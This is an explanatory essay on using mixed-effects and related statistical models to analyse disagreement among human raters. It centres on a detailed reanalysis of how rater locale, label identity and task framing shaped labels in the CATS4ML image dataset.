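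The terms rᵢ and vⱼ are random intercepts. The analyst assumes that the raters' departures follow a bell curve centred on 0, estimates the variance of that curve, and does the same for the items. This suits raters, because a project usually wants to know about the wider pool of people it could have hired. Fixed effects suit categories that matter in themselves, such as India or "coach". The word "mixed" means that a model has both kinds of term, as *Fitting Linear Mixed-Effects Models using lme4* (2014), the paper on a widely used software package, explains. With the three factors added, the equation becomes:

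log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + locale + label + task + rᵢ + vⱼ

A linear mixed model has the same terms on the right-hand side but predicts the 0 or 1 directly. Parrish and colleagues chose this version. Its coefficients are easy to read, since 0.05 means five percentage points more "yes" answers. However, it can predict probabilities below 0% or above 100%. It also treats the residual variance as equal for all items, although 0/1 answers have a variance of 0.25 when half the raters say "yes" and only about 0.05 when 95% do.

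The choice between a linear and a logistic model also affects which interactions appear. Suppose raters in one country are slightly readier to say "yes" to everything, by 0.5 on the log-odds scale. Their acceptance rate would be 62% on an item that 50% of raters elsewhere accept, and 97% on an item that 95% accept. A logistic model accounts for both differences with a single locale effect and no interaction. In a linear model, the gap is 12 points for the first item and 2 for the second, so if the items carry different labels, locale appears to matter more for one label than for the other. A small locale-by-label interaction in a linear model may therefore come from the scale alone.

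### Turning variances into shares

Dividing the variance requires a value for the residual variance, which is the variance that raters and items don't explain. A logistic model has no error term from which to estimate it, so statisticians imagine a continuous leaning behind each answer, with the rater saying "yes" when the leaning is above a threshold. The unexplained part of the leaning follows a logistic distribution, so the residual variance is π²/3, or about 3.29. In the closely related probit model, the unexplained part follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1 (*Sufficient Sample Size and Power in Multilevel Ordinal Logistic Regression Models*).

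Suppose a project estimates a rater variance of 0.3 and an item variance of 2.0. Adding the label as a fixed effect then reduces the item variance to 1.4. The figures are invented, and the example assumes that nothing else changes:

| Source | Variance before | Share before | Variance after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 0.30 | 5% | 0.30 | 5% |
| Label identity | not in model | – | 0.60 | 11% |
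| Items | 2.00 | 36% | 1.40 | 25% |
| Residual | 3.29 | 59% | 3.29 | 59% |
| Total | 5.59 | 100% | 5.59 | 100% |

Label identity explains 0.6 of the original between-item variance of 2.0, or 30%. The remaining 1.4 is variation between images that carry the same word, for example between a clear photograph of a robin and one in which the robin is a distant speck. The variances in the table give a marginal R² of 11%, which is the share that the fixed effects explain, and a conditional R² of 41%, which also includes the random intercepts.

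The 59% residual comes from the value of 3.29, which is the same for every dataset, so it does not measure careless clicking. *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient* (Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth, 2017) describes an alternative that approximates shares on the scale of the recorded answers. It replaces 3.29 with 1 ÷ (p(1 − p)), where p is the overall rate of "yes". This is 4 when the rate is 50% and 11.1 when it is 90%. With the example's variances, the item share is then 32% or 15% respectively, instead of 36%. Shares of variance are therefore hard to compare across reports unless each report states its scale.

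The raters' share of the variance also depends on which pictures are chosen. If the project adds many obvious birds and obvious non-birds, the item variance might rise to 10. The raters' share would then drop from 5% to 2%, although the raters are no more alike than before.

### Raters within locales, items within labels

R2 works in India in every row of the table of judgements, so locale cannot explain why R2 accepts one picture and rejects another. The main effect of locale, meaning its average effect across all words and tasks, can only explain why R2 says "yes" more or less often than raters elsewhere. In the example, it can therefore account for at most the rater variance of 0.3, or 5% of the total, even if all the raters in each country were identical. Subtracting each rater's own average before the analysis also subtracts the locale averages, so no main effect of locale remains.

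Label identity is likewise constant within an item. Its main effect can explain why one item gets more "yes" answers than another, but not why two raters disagree about the same item. It can account for at most the item variance of 2.0, or 36% of the total. Label identity will therefore usually look more important than locale simply because pictures differ more than raters do.

Task framing can vary within both raters and items if every rater answers both versions of the question. In Parrish and colleagues' study, each rater did only one task, so task framing, like locale, was constant within a rater.

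Nesting also limits the precision of a locale effect estimate. With 20 raters in each of two countries and a rater variance of 0.3, the standard error of the difference between countries is at least √(0.3/20 + 0.3/20), or 0.17. To pass the usual significance test, the difference would have to reach about 0.34 on the log-odds scale, enough to turn a 50% item into a 58% item. Labeling more images would not lower this minimum standard error, because it depends on the number of raters.

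A model without rater intercepts hides this limit because it treats every judgement as independent evidence about the rater's group. Maurer and colleagues showed this by reanalysing ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were. With random intercepts for comments only, several differences by age and race were highly significant. For example, raters aged 25 to 29 scored comments 0.30 points lower on the five-point scale than the comparison group, with a standard error of 0.04. Adding rater intercepts left the difference at 0.30 but raised the standard error to 0.16, and none of the group differences remained significant. The groups may still differ, but the study had too few raters, who varied too much, to show it.

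Some analysts also use random intercepts for the larger group. *Quality Assured* (2024), a study of image annotation, uses one for each company and another for each annotator within a company. This approach needs enough groups to estimate how much they vary. Two or three countries are too few, so analysts usually treat rater locale as a fixed effect.

### Label variance is not disagreement

Label variance is all the variation in the recorded answers, including differences between items on which everyone agrees. Raters disagree when they give different answers to the same item. Suppose every rater says "no" to every picture labelled "chopsticks" and "yes" to every picture labelled "athlete". Label identity then explains all the variance, even though no raters disagree.

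The table below compares this case with two others. Each percentage is the share of raters in a country who say "yes". The last column is the chance that two raters, picked at random from large and equal groups in the two countries, give different answers to an item.

| Invented case | US, "chopsticks" | India, "chopsticks" | US, "athlete" | India, "athlete" | Two raters differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
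| Words differ, raters agree | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Raters split within each country | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Countries read the words in opposite ways | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

When the countries read the words in opposite ways, each word and each country averages 50% "yes". The main effects of label and locale are therefore zero, even though label and locale together determine every answer. An analyst who looked only at main effects would miss the disagreement.

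The item intercepts, like the label effect, capture what raters have in common. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* explains that if every judge found smiling faces more attractive, the variance from smiling would count as shared. In the worked example, the items' 36% therefore mostly measures how far raters agree about which pictures deserve a "yes".

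In Parrish and colleagues' data, 702 of the 877 pairs for "chopsticks" were a clear "no" and 630 of the 767 pairs for "athlete" were a clear "yes". Much of the difference between these two labels must therefore be label variance that involves little disagreement between raters.

A label effect can still change the amount of disagreement indirectly. If 95% of raters say "yes" to an item, two random raters differ about 10% of the time. If a different label lowers that rate to 50%, they differ half the time. A drop from 95% to 5% would be a much larger label effect but wouldn't change how often they differ. Readers therefore can't tell much about disagreement from the size of a label coefficient unless the analyst also reports the rates of "yes".

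Perfect agreement also makes the model hard to fit. If no rater says "yes" to "chopsticks", the best-fitting log-odds for that word is minus infinity, so the software cannot find a finite estimate. *Anonpsy* (2026), in which five psychiatrists judged case histories, used a Bayesian model to handle very lopsided yes-or-no answers. Such models start from a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before anyone looks at the data, and this keeps the estimates finite.

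### Interactions and differences in spread

Raters in different countries can give different answers to the same items, and a locale-by-label interaction measures whether that gap changes from word to word. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) uses a model of this form for online posts, in which each online community has its own coefficient for the difference between raters who share its identity and raters who do not. A model of image labels could similarly have a separate locale coefficient for each word.

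Raters can also disagree about a word in ways that their country does not explain. Suppose the rater variance is 0.1 for "pizza" and 1.5 for "coach", and the average rater has a 50% chance of saying "yes" to an item. For "pizza", raters one standard deviation below and above the average say "yes" with probabilities of 42% and 58%. For "coach", the probabilities are 23% and 77%. The average rate of "yes" could be identical for both words, so a model with only one intercept per rater would not reveal the difference in rater variance.

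The analyst adds random slopes to let each rater respond differently to each word. *Natural Language Inference with Mixed Effects* (2020) describes random intercepts as suited to relatively shallow differences, where annotators express the same underlying judgement with different responses, and random slopes as suited to deeper ones. For image labels, a rater who says "yes" readily shows the shallow kind of difference, and a rater who thinks a toy duck is a bird shows the deeper kind.

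Leaving out random slopes can make a personal habit look like a national one. For example, five raters in each of two countries might each judge 200 pictures labelled "coach". If nine of the ten say "yes" half the time and the other always says "yes", one country's rate is 60% and the other's is 50%. That difference is 4.5 standard errors if the analyst treats the 2,000 answers as independent, but only one standard error if the analyst compares the ten raters' averages. If "coach" were one of many words, a single intercept for the unusual rater would absorb little of the difference, because it would apply equally to every word.

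Random slopes require a lot of data and computing time, and many studies omit them. Maurer and colleagues left them out, calling them infeasible with so many predictors. To test whether interactions replicate, they split the 4,309 raters of a toxicity dataset into two similar groups and fitted a model to each. Only about half of the notable effects appeared in both groups. A difference in how raters in Egypt responded to abusive words appeared in just one. This is a reason to be cautious about any single locale-by-label effect, especially when each country has only a few dozen raters.

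### Significance and size

Analysts commonly compare a model that includes a factor with one that leaves it out. In the formulas below, log L is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the recorded answers, k is the number of estimated quantities, and n is the number of judgements.

| Measure | Calculation | What it assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio test | 2 × (log L with factor − log L without) | Whether chance alone could explain the better fit |
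| AIC (Akaike information criterion) | 2k − 2 log L | Expected accuracy in predicting new answers |
| BIC (Bayesian information criterion) | k ln n − 2 log L | Support for the model, with a heavier penalty for complexity |
| Unique variance | R² with all factors − R² without this one | How much variance this factor alone explains |

Lower AIC and BIC values are better. Neither number means anything in isolation, and only models of the same answers are comparable.

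Suppose a project has 300,000 judgements, and adding locale takes two coefficients and raises log L by 20. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 40, a value that high would occur by chance about twice in a billion tries. AIC falls by 36 and BIC by 15, so all three measures favour the model with locale. But averaged over the 300,000 judgements, the new model makes each one only about 0.007% more probable. Parrish and colleagues' locale model improved on their baseline by nearly the same amount.

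Tiny effects are statistically significant in large datasets because standard errors shrink as answers accumulate. With 150,000 independent answers to each of two versions of a question, a difference between 50.0% and 50.4% "yes" is significant at the usual 5% level but explains less than 0.002% of the variance. Assuming independence is optimistic, though it is nearly right for a change of wording if every rater answers both versions and reacts similarly. It is badly wrong for locale, because the number of raters limits the precision of that estimate. BIC has a related weakness because software normally sets n to the number of rows, even when the factor varies only between a few dozen raters.

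Unique variance instead measures the size of a factor's contribution. *partR2* (Stoffel, Nakagawa and Schielzeth, 2021) calculates it by removing the factor from the full model and measuring how much the explained variance falls. For example, locale and task together might explain 10% of the variance, task alone 8% and locale alone 3%. The unique variance of locale is then 10 − 8 = 2%, and that of task is 10 − 3 = 7%. The remaining 1% is shared and cannot be attributed to either factor alone. Shared variance arises when factors overlap, for example if the raters in one country do only one version of the task.

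This works well for separate main effects but poorly once the model includes interactions. An interaction between locale and label is built from both factors, so it usually overlaps with each of them. Stoffel and colleagues describe several ways to calculate a main effect's share in that case, which give different results. They also recommend simulating repeatedly from the fitted model to get a margin of error, which is particularly useful for a factor that explains only 1% or 2% of the variance.

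Nakagawa and colleagues warn against judging a model by R² alone and recommend also using measures such as AIC and checking the model's assumptions. Statisticians also disagree about how to define R² for models with several levels of variation. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* notes that some versions are unstable and can be negative.

Unique variance is more informative than a p-value for studying why raters disagree. But like any share of total variance, a factor's unique share can be large because the factor separates easy "yes" items from easy "no" items, on which raters mostly agree.

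### Why raters need to repeat items

In most image datasets, each rater judges an item once. If 70% of raters call a drawing of a robin a bird, the answers don't show whether the raters hold firm and opposite views about drawings or whether each of them wavers and says "yes" with a probability of 70%.

*Consistency is Key* proposes asking raters the same question again. This would separate stable views from wavering, because a rater who gives one answer 70% of the time and the other 30% would give matching answers only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The variance that comes from raters' stable views about particular items is called the rater-by-item interaction. Without repeated answers, a linear model mixes this variance with noise in its residual, and a logistic model of single yes-or-no answers cannot estimate it separately.

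In research on taste, *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* uses the "beholder index", the proportion of stable variation in ratings that comes from private taste. Each participant has to rate every face twice. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations* fits a model with separate terms for the individual, the image, the combination of the two, and exposure, since people may rate a picture differently the second time they see it. Raters who remember their first answer may also repeat it to be consistent, which would make their views seem more stable than they are.

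Rater intercepts are ambiguous for a different reason. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* notes that a rater's high average rating might reflect a tendency to find people attractive or just a habit of using the top of the scale. The study therefore counts only the interaction as evidence of personal taste. Similarly, a rater who often says "yes" to "bird" may have a broad idea of what counts as a bird or may say "yes" whenever in doubt.

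Individual raters can be substantially inconsistent. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, had raters judge the safety of 990 chatbot conversations on 25 questions, then do so again four months later. Of the nineteen raters who took part both times, eleven contradicted themselves at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times, which is at least 13% of that rater's repeated answers. The rate for images may well be lower, because chatbot safety is more open to interpretation than whether a photo shows a pizza. But attributing all unexplained variance to differences of perspective assumes that each rater is perfectly consistent.

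### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed from the 1960s, divides variance in much the same way but uses the components to estimate how dependable an average score would be under a different design, such as one with more raters. It treats each score as one sample from all the scores that other raters, occasions or questions might have produced.

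*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) applies a formula of this kind to ratings of dialogues. For images, with k different raters per item, it would be:

reliability = item variance ÷ (item variance + (rater variance + residual variance) ÷ k)

With the variances of 2.0, 0.3 and 3.29 from the worked example, reliability is 0.36 for one rater, 0.74 for five and 0.91 for nineteen. These figures describe how well the average answer separates items across all labels. Accounting for label identity reduces the item variance to 1.4, so the reliability of five raters for separating images that share a label is only 0.66.

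The formula treats differences between items as signal and all other variation as error. This suits a project that needs one reliable score for each image. It suits the crowd truth view poorly, because a stable difference in how two countries use a word would count as error, and its effect on the average would shrink as raters were added.

### Dawid and Skene's error model

*Maximum likelihood estimation of observer error-rates using the EM algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) assumes that each item has one true category, which is unknown. Each rater has a table of error rates that gives the probability of each answer for each true category. The method starts with a guess at the true categories, such as the majority answers, and uses it to estimate each rater's error rates. It then uses the error rates to update the probability of each category for each item, and repeats the two steps until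 the estimates converge.

Suppose half the pictures show birds. A generous rater says "yes" to 95% of the bird pictures and 30% of the others, while a strict rater says "yes" to 60% of the bird pictures and 2% of the others. If the generous rater says "yes" to a picture and the strict one says "no", the probability that it shows a bird is (0.95 × 0.40) ÷ (0.95 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.98), or 56%. If both say "yes", the probability is 99%.

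Dawid and Skene's model is more flexible than a random intercept in that it separates missed birds from false ones. It also handles raters who are careless or who consistently make the same mistake. But it cannot represent an item with two reasonable answers. If most raters come from one country, their reading of "coach" tends to become the estimated truth, and raters elsewhere appear to have high error rates. The basic model also assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true category, which is false when people from one country share an interpretation. The model is therefore a sensible choice for deciding whether a distant speck is a bird or a kite, but a poor one for testing whether locale changes what a word means.

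### Bayesian multilevel models

A mixed-effects model is also called a multilevel model. A Bayesian version combines a prior with the data to produce a range of plausible values for every effect. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) applied such models to safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations. The 252 raters were in the United States and India, and at least 60 of them marked each conversation as safe, unsafe or unsure. The models had crossed intercepts for raters and conversations, and fixed effects for race, gender, age and education. The team then tested whether the effects of gender, age and education depended on race.

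The benefit is clearest for small groups. Only ten raters identified as Indigenous, and in one model, those among them with no more than a high-school education seemed especially likely to call conversations unsafe, compared with White raters. The estimated interaction was 1.14 on a scale where the residual has a standard deviation of 1, but the 95% interval ran from −0.23 to 2.75. Homan and colleagues put the probability that the effect is positive at 94%. That figure is a fair summary of weak evidence, but they also call the result "striking", which is too strong for a subgroup of ten people at most.

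They compared the models by estimating how well each would predict answers it had not been fitted to, using measures that include a generalised form of AIC. Adding the interactions with race improved the predictive score from −47,374 to −47,349, while the conditional R² stayed at 0.60. They concluded that the two models predict about equally well and preferred the one with interactions because it gives a more detailed account. The baseline model without demographic factors scored far worse, at −56,412. However, 44 raters had not reported their race, and the software probably dropped their answers from the demographic models. Because the score is a sum over all answers, dropping these raters, 17% of the total, would move it roughly 17% closer to zero even if demographic factors did not improve the predictions.

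None of the main models had a term for locale, even though the team had recruited raters by country. South Asian raters were more likely than White raters to report a problem, but many of the South Asian raters probably worked in India, so locale may explain part of the difference. A Bayesian model is no better than an ordinary one at separating two factors that coincide in the data. Homan and colleagues also did not model how particular raters might respond differently to particular conversations, beyond a general sensitivity to severe content.

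Priors can also help when there are too many possible effects to examine one by one. Maurer and colleagues used a "horseshoe" prior, which pushes small or uncertain effects towards zero and barely changes large, well-supported ones. Their final models took almost 58 days of computing time in total. A study of 23 words, three countries and two tasks has far fewer effects to estimate, so a Bayesian model with random slopes for raters would probably be practical.

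## The CATS4ML study: locale, label and task in one dataset

Parrish and colleagues varied rater locale, label identity and task framing in a single dataset. Their 2023 preprint reports the labelling experiments and the mixed-effects models. The 2024 version, a workshop paper with Susan Hao as an additional author, adds a calculation of how much variance each factor explains. Label identity ranks first by a wide margin in the mixed-effects models, but task framing ranks first in the variance calculation. Rater locale ranks last in both.

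### A contest to fool image classifiers

The images came from CATS4ML (Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning), a public contest that Google researchers ran in early 2021. Aroyo and Paritosh (2021), in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, asked for photographs that people can interpret reliably but classifiers get wrong with high confidence. Contestants searched 1.3 million photographs from Open Images, according to the organisers' slides for them, *CATS4ML* (2021). They submitted image-label pairs and scored points when human raters disagreed with the machine's label. Paritosh (2021), in *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification*, used the submissions to catalogue the ways classifiers fail.

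Four of the ten contestants were from the United States, two each from Australia and India, and one each from Japan and the Netherlands. They submitted more than 14,000 pairs, and 10,668 remained after the organisers removed invalid and duplicate entries. These covered 23 labels: eight objects, nine roles and professions, three events, and three concepts that Parrish and colleagues call abstract ("child", "smile" and "selfie"). Contestants chose which labels to work on, so "bird" has 2,781 pairs and "nurse" only 45.

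Classifiers got many of the pairs wrong. Parrish and colleagues tested six Google models on the 6,564 pairs for which raters reached a clear answer. All six models were wrong on 11% of these pairs, and all six were right on 27%.

Contestants looked for difficult cases, so the amount of disagreement in this dataset doesn't show how much raters would disagree about ordinary photographs. The contest also affected the differences between labels. The slides used "muffin" as a worked example, showing contestants how to find pictures listed under that word that might not contain a muffin. Raters later rejected 428 of the 539 "muffin" pairs but accepted 630 of the 767 "athlete" pairs. Contestants had apparently looked for pictures wrongly listed under "muffin" and for pictures of athletes that the dataset had failed to label. A label's rate of "yes" answers therefore depends partly on the tactics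 of ten people, and one prolific contestant could have largely determined it.

### Two labelling tasks

In Task 1, professional raters answered a direct question about whether a label applied to an image, in a system they already used for other work. In Task 2, a different group saw an image, a label and a machine's prediction of "yes" or "no", and judged whether the prediction was right. Parrish and colleagues converted these answers into judgements about the image. For example, if the machine had predicted "no" for "lipstick" and the rater thought the prediction was wrong, the converted answer was "yes".

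| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the label apply to the image? | Was the machine right about the label? |
| Answers | For example "Bird", "Not Bird", "Unable to tell" | "Yes", "No", "Unsure", plus a reason for any machine error |
| Raters | 23 US, 13 India, 5 Canada | 22 US, 34 India |
| Planned answers per pair | 7 US, 7 India, 5 Canada | 7 US, 7 India |
| Pairs | 10,668 | 8,326 |
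| Preparation | No specific training | Guidelines defining seven types of machine error |
| Changing earlier answers | Not possible | Possible |

Task 2 covered only pairs for which at least one classifier had disagreed with the majority in Task 1 or the Task 1 raters had disagreed substantially among themselves.

A difference between the two sets of answers could therefore come from the question, the machine's prediction, the guidelines, the interface or the people. Two features of Task 2 could also change the answers without changing what raters thought of the picture. Raters who said the machine was wrong had to choose a reason, so agreeing with it was less work. And when the machine predicted "no", a rater who thought the label applied had to answer "no" to disagree, so anyone who lost track of the double negative would have recorded the opposite of what they meant.

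Locale is also hard to isolate. Parrish and colleagues recruited raters from professional pools, paid them according to local norms and collected no other information about them. A difference between the Indian and American pools could therefore reflect experience, age or management as well as country.

Some of the published counts are inconsistent. There were only five Canadian raters, so five Canadian answers per pair would require each of them to have labelled all 10,668 pairs. The busiest rater in Task 1 labelled 9,932, so some pairs must have had fewer than five Canadian answers. The preprint also gives a total of 91.2 hours for Task 1. At the stated 5.6 seconds per pair, that is enough time for about 58,600 answers, less than a third of the roughly 194,000 the raters gave.

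### Labels that divided the raters

With the answers from both tasks combined, 40.3% of the pairs were a clear "yes", 21.2% were a clear "no", and 38.5% had no supermajority. That is a high share for a contest that asked for pictures people can interpret reliably. It varied greatly from label to label:

| Label | Pairs | Share with no supermajority |
|---|---|---|
| Coach | 215 | 87% |
| Thanksgiving | 94 | 83% |
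| Teacher | 57 | 72% |
| Funeral | 145 | 68% |
| Bird | 2,781 | 52% |
| Lipstick | 936 | 50% |
| Pizza | 164 | 40% |
| Smile | 1,035 | 25% |
| Athlete | 767 | 16% |
| Chopsticks | 877 | 8% |
| Graduation | 55 | 5% |

Roles and events often depend on facts that a photograph does not show. In one "Thanksgiving" example, raters saw a meal but could not know the date or the occasion. Most of them therefore lacked the information to judge the label, and "unsure" was the most common answer in all three countries (50% in the United States, 60% in Canada and 75% in India), even though one might have expected the word to divide North American raters from Indian ones. Raters also could not tell whether people in white coats were physicians or worked in another profession that wears them.

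Raters disagreed on more than half of the image-label pairs for "bird", even though it is a concrete word. Parrish and colleagues mention paintings of birds, a sports team's bird mascot and a whole roast chicken. Raters could see what these images showed but had to decide whether the word "bird" applied.

A label's place in the table still depends on which pictures contestants found. "Graduation" may be an easy label, or contestants may have submitted easy pictures of it. Only three of its 55 pairs lacked a supermajority, so a few different submissions would have changed that share noticeably.

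Task 2 also collected explanations for the classifiers' errors, but not for the raters' disagreements. Parrish and colleagues counted a reason when at least a quarter of the raters chose it. Among 4,671 pairs that had a clear human answer and had fooled at least one classifier, raters blamed an unusual depiction for 1,768, misleading background for 1,294, a visually similar object for 1,083 and an ambiguous label for only 117. These counts leave out every pair on which people failed to agree, so they don't show that ambiguous words are a minor cause of human disagreement.

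### Raters in three countries

Parrish and colleagues illustrate the effect of locale with two drawings labelled "bird", one of which shows only a skeleton. The answers from Task 1 were:

| Drawing | Raters | Yes | Unsure | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | United States | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| First | Canada | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| First | India | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Second | United States | 92% | 0% | 8% |
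| Second | Canada | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Second | India | 0% | 86% | 14% |

The contrast is large, although Indian raters mostly answered "unsure" rather than rejecting the label. They may have had a different idea of what counts as a bird, or they may have used the "Unable to tell" button differently. The American percentages are also odd, because a split of 92% to 8% requires at least twelve raters, not seven.

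Parrish and colleagues picked these examples at random from pairs that had already split by locale, so the examples show that such splits occur but not how often. Some splits would also occur by chance. For instance, "unsure" was the most common answer in Task 1 for 2,039 pairs. If each rater independently had a 50% chance of choosing it on each of those pairs, all seven Indian raters would choose it on about 16 of them.

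The agreement scores cover the whole dataset. Parrish and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha within each pool and cross-replication reliability between pools:

| Raters compared | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Within India | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Within the United States | 0.53 (2023) or 0.57 (2024) | 0.13 |
| Within Canada | 0.38 | – |
| India with United States | 0.54 | 0.18 |
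| India with Canada | 0.47 | – |
| United States with Canada | 0.51 | – |

The alpha for American raters on Task 1 is 0.5349 in the preprint and 0.5739 in the 2024 version. The later figure is probably a copying error, because it matches the alpha for Indian raters to four decimal places.

Parrish and colleagues conclude from these scores that a rater's locale affected how that rater labelled images. In Task 1, Indian raters did agree with one another slightly more than with Americans (0.57 against 0.54). American raters did not, if the preprint's alpha of 0.53 is the correct one. The cross-pool scores also need correcting for disagreement within each pool, but Parrish and colleagues do not report the normalised form. Dividing each cross-pool score by the square root of the product of the two alphas gives these values:

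| Pools | Cross-pool score | Divisor | Normalised value |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and United States, Task 1 | 0.543 | 0.554 | 0.98 |
| India and Canada, Task 1 | 0.465 | 0.467 | 1.00 |
| United States and Canada, Task 1 | 0.509 | 0.450 | 1.13 |
| India and United States, Task 2 | 0.185 | 0.217 | 0.85 |

Using the 2024 figure for the American alpha changes the first value to 0.95 and the third to 1.09. A value of 1 means that raters from different countries disagree no more than the disagreement within each country predicts. So in Task 1, locale made almost no difference overall to which pictures received which answers. Canadian raters even agreed more with Americans (0.51) than with one another (0.38). But there were only five Canadians, so each took part in 40% of the comparisons within that pool, and one erratic rater could have lowered the Canadian alpha considerably.

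The calculation is approximate because it uses alpha instead of kappa, the measure that Wong and colleagues use within each pool. If raters in the same pool differ in how readily they say "yes", alpha is somewhat lower than kappa, which makes the normalised values too high. This may partly explain why one of them is above 1, though Wong and colleagues note that the correction they took the formula from can exceed 1 anyway.

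The normalised value of 0.85 for Task 2 allows for a larger effect of locale, but it depends heavily on the very low American alpha of 0.13. It would be 0.97 if that alpha were 0.10, and 0.72 if the alpha were 0.18.

Countries can also differ over particular words even when the value for the whole dataset is near 1. Raters in every country rejected most "chopsticks" pairs and accepted most "athlete" pairs, and this shared pattern raises agreement between countries. "Coach" makes up only 2% of the pairs, so even a sharp national difference over its meaning would hardly change the overall score. Kappa also doesn't count it as disagreement when one country's raters say "yes" more often. The scores therefore weaken the general claim that locale affected the labels, but they don't rule out either of these narrower differences.

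### The same pairs in both tasks

To see whether task framing changed the labels, Parrish and colleagues compared the supermajority results of the two tasks for the same pairs:

| Task 1 result | Task 2: yes | Task 2: ambiguous | Task 2: no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2,714 | 464 | 6 |
| Ambiguous | 1,561 | 1,787 | 325 |
| No | 9 | 614 | 845 |

2,979 pairs (35.8%) changed category. Nearly all of them moved into or out of the ambiguous category, and only 15 switched between "yes" and "no".

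Some changes would have occurred even if Task 2 had repeated Task 1 exactly, because each result depends on a small panel. A clear answer required 13 of 19 votes in Task 1 and 10 of 14 in Task 2. Suppose 70% of all potential raters would say "yes" to a picture in either task. Two random panels of these sizes would still put the picture in different categories 47% of the time. If everyone would say "yes", the figure would be zero. Without a second run of Task 1, it is impossible to tell how much of the 35.8% the task caused.

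Individual raters also change their answers. In *The Confusion is Real* (2026), participants labelled some images twice, in separate questionnaires, and gave 17% of the duplicates a different label the second time. For one photograph of a boy, 71% of the participants changed their answer. Those participants chose from more labels than the CATS4ML raters did, so the 17% is not a baseline for CATS4ML, but it shows how much answers can change when the task stays the same.

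The direction of the changes is better evidence of a real difference between the tasks. Chance alone should produce roughly as many moves towards "yes" as towards "no", but 2,184 of the changes were towards "yes" (from "no" to ambiguous, or from either to "yes") and only 795 were towards "no". Raters were evidently more willing to accept the labels in Task 2, which could be due to the new question or to the new raters, since no rater did both tasks. Less frequent use of "unsure" could also explain part of the shift, because it would move pairs out of the ambiguous category.

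The machine's prediction is another possible cause. Parrish and colleagues show one randomly chosen pair for each kind of change:

| Label | Machine's prediction | Task 1: yes / no | Task 2: yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | No | 68% / 32% | 29% / 71% |
| Chopsticks | No | 84% / 5% | 64% / 36% |
| Canoe | Yes | 16% / 74% | 71% / 21% |
| Firefighter | Yes | 16% / 68% | 50% / 36% |
| Smile | No | 0% / 47% | 7% / 93% |
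| Bird | No (2023) or yes (2024) | 32% / 5% | 93% / 7% |

The answers moved towards the machine's prediction in the first five cases. For the bird, the two versions give opposite predictions, but the text of both says that raters contradicted the machine, so the prediction was probably "no". Six pairs are too few for a conclusion, but the full data could provide a much better test. If predictions swayed raters, pairs with a prediction of "yes" should have moved towards "yes" and the others towards "no". Parrish and colleagues do not report this comparison, and it would still be weaker evidence than an experiment that assigned predictions at random.

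Much of the drop in overall alpha, from 0.47 in Task 1 to 0.20 in Task 2, may come from the choice of pairs rather than from Task 2 being harder or more confusing. Task 2 left out 2,342 pairs (22% of the total), most of which were probably easy. If raters had agreed perfectly on all of them in Task 1, and expected disagreement stayed the same, leaving them out would by itself reduce the Task 1 alpha to about 0.33. A fair comparison needs a Task 1 alpha for the same 8,326 pairs used in Task 2, which neither version contains.

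### What the model fits measure

Parrish and colleagues fitted their mixed-effects models to the combined answers from both tasks, starting from a baseline with only random intercepts for raters and items. The table gives the improvement over that baseline:

| Added to the baseline | Fall in AIC | Fall in BIC | Parameters in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater locale | 35 | 14 | 6 |
| Task framing | 42 | 32 | 5 |
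| Label identity | 7,642 | 7,430 | 24 |
| All three, without interactions | 7,705 | 7,461 | 27 |
| All three, with interactions | 18,132 | 17,029 | 108 |

Adding the interactions to the three-factor model lowers AIC by a further 10,428. Every factor is statistically significant (p < 0.001).

The parameter counts in the last column do not appear in either version. They are calculated from the AIC and BIC formulas in *What is in the model?* (Xu, Ferreira and Tegge, 2025). BIC minus AIC equals k(ln n − 2), where k is the number of parameters and n the number of judgements. The difference for the baseline model is 42.5, which with about 300,000 judgements gives four parameters: the overall average, the rater variance, the item variance and a residual variance. A logistic model would have no residual variance to estimate. *Fitting Linear Mixed-Effects Models using lme4* counts parameters the same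 way in its worked examples, which confirms that the models were linear.

The gap for the label model is 254.7, which gives 24 parameters, 20 more than the baseline. A factor with 23 labels would add 22, so the models seem to have included only 21 labels. The parameter count for the interactive model also fits 21 labels. With three locales in Task 1 and two in Task 2, there are 105 possible combinations, and the three variances bring the total to 108. Parrish and colleagues do not report leaving out or merging any labels.

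It would be wrong to read the falls in AIC as showing that label identity matters about 200 times as much as locale. Label identity can help to explain differences among more than 10,000 items, whereas locale and task can only help to explain average differences among 97 raters. For a factor of this kind, twice the gain in log-likelihood is roughly the number of raters (or items) multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio between their variance before and after. Applied to the published fits, this gives:

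| Factor | What it can explain | Approximate share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Label identity | Variance between items | 51% |
| Task framing | Variance between raters | 37% |
| Rater locale | Variance between raters | 33% |
| Task and locale together | Variance between raters | 51% |

By this estimate, locale explains about a third of the differences in how readily raters say "yes". Part of that third overlaps with the effect of task, because the Canadians did only Task 1. The estimate also fits the normalised agreement scores, since raters in one country may have a higher threshold for saying "yes" but still rank the pictures similarly by how convincing they are. Because the models count "unsure" as not "yes", a national habit of choosing "unsure" would have the same effect as a higher threshold.

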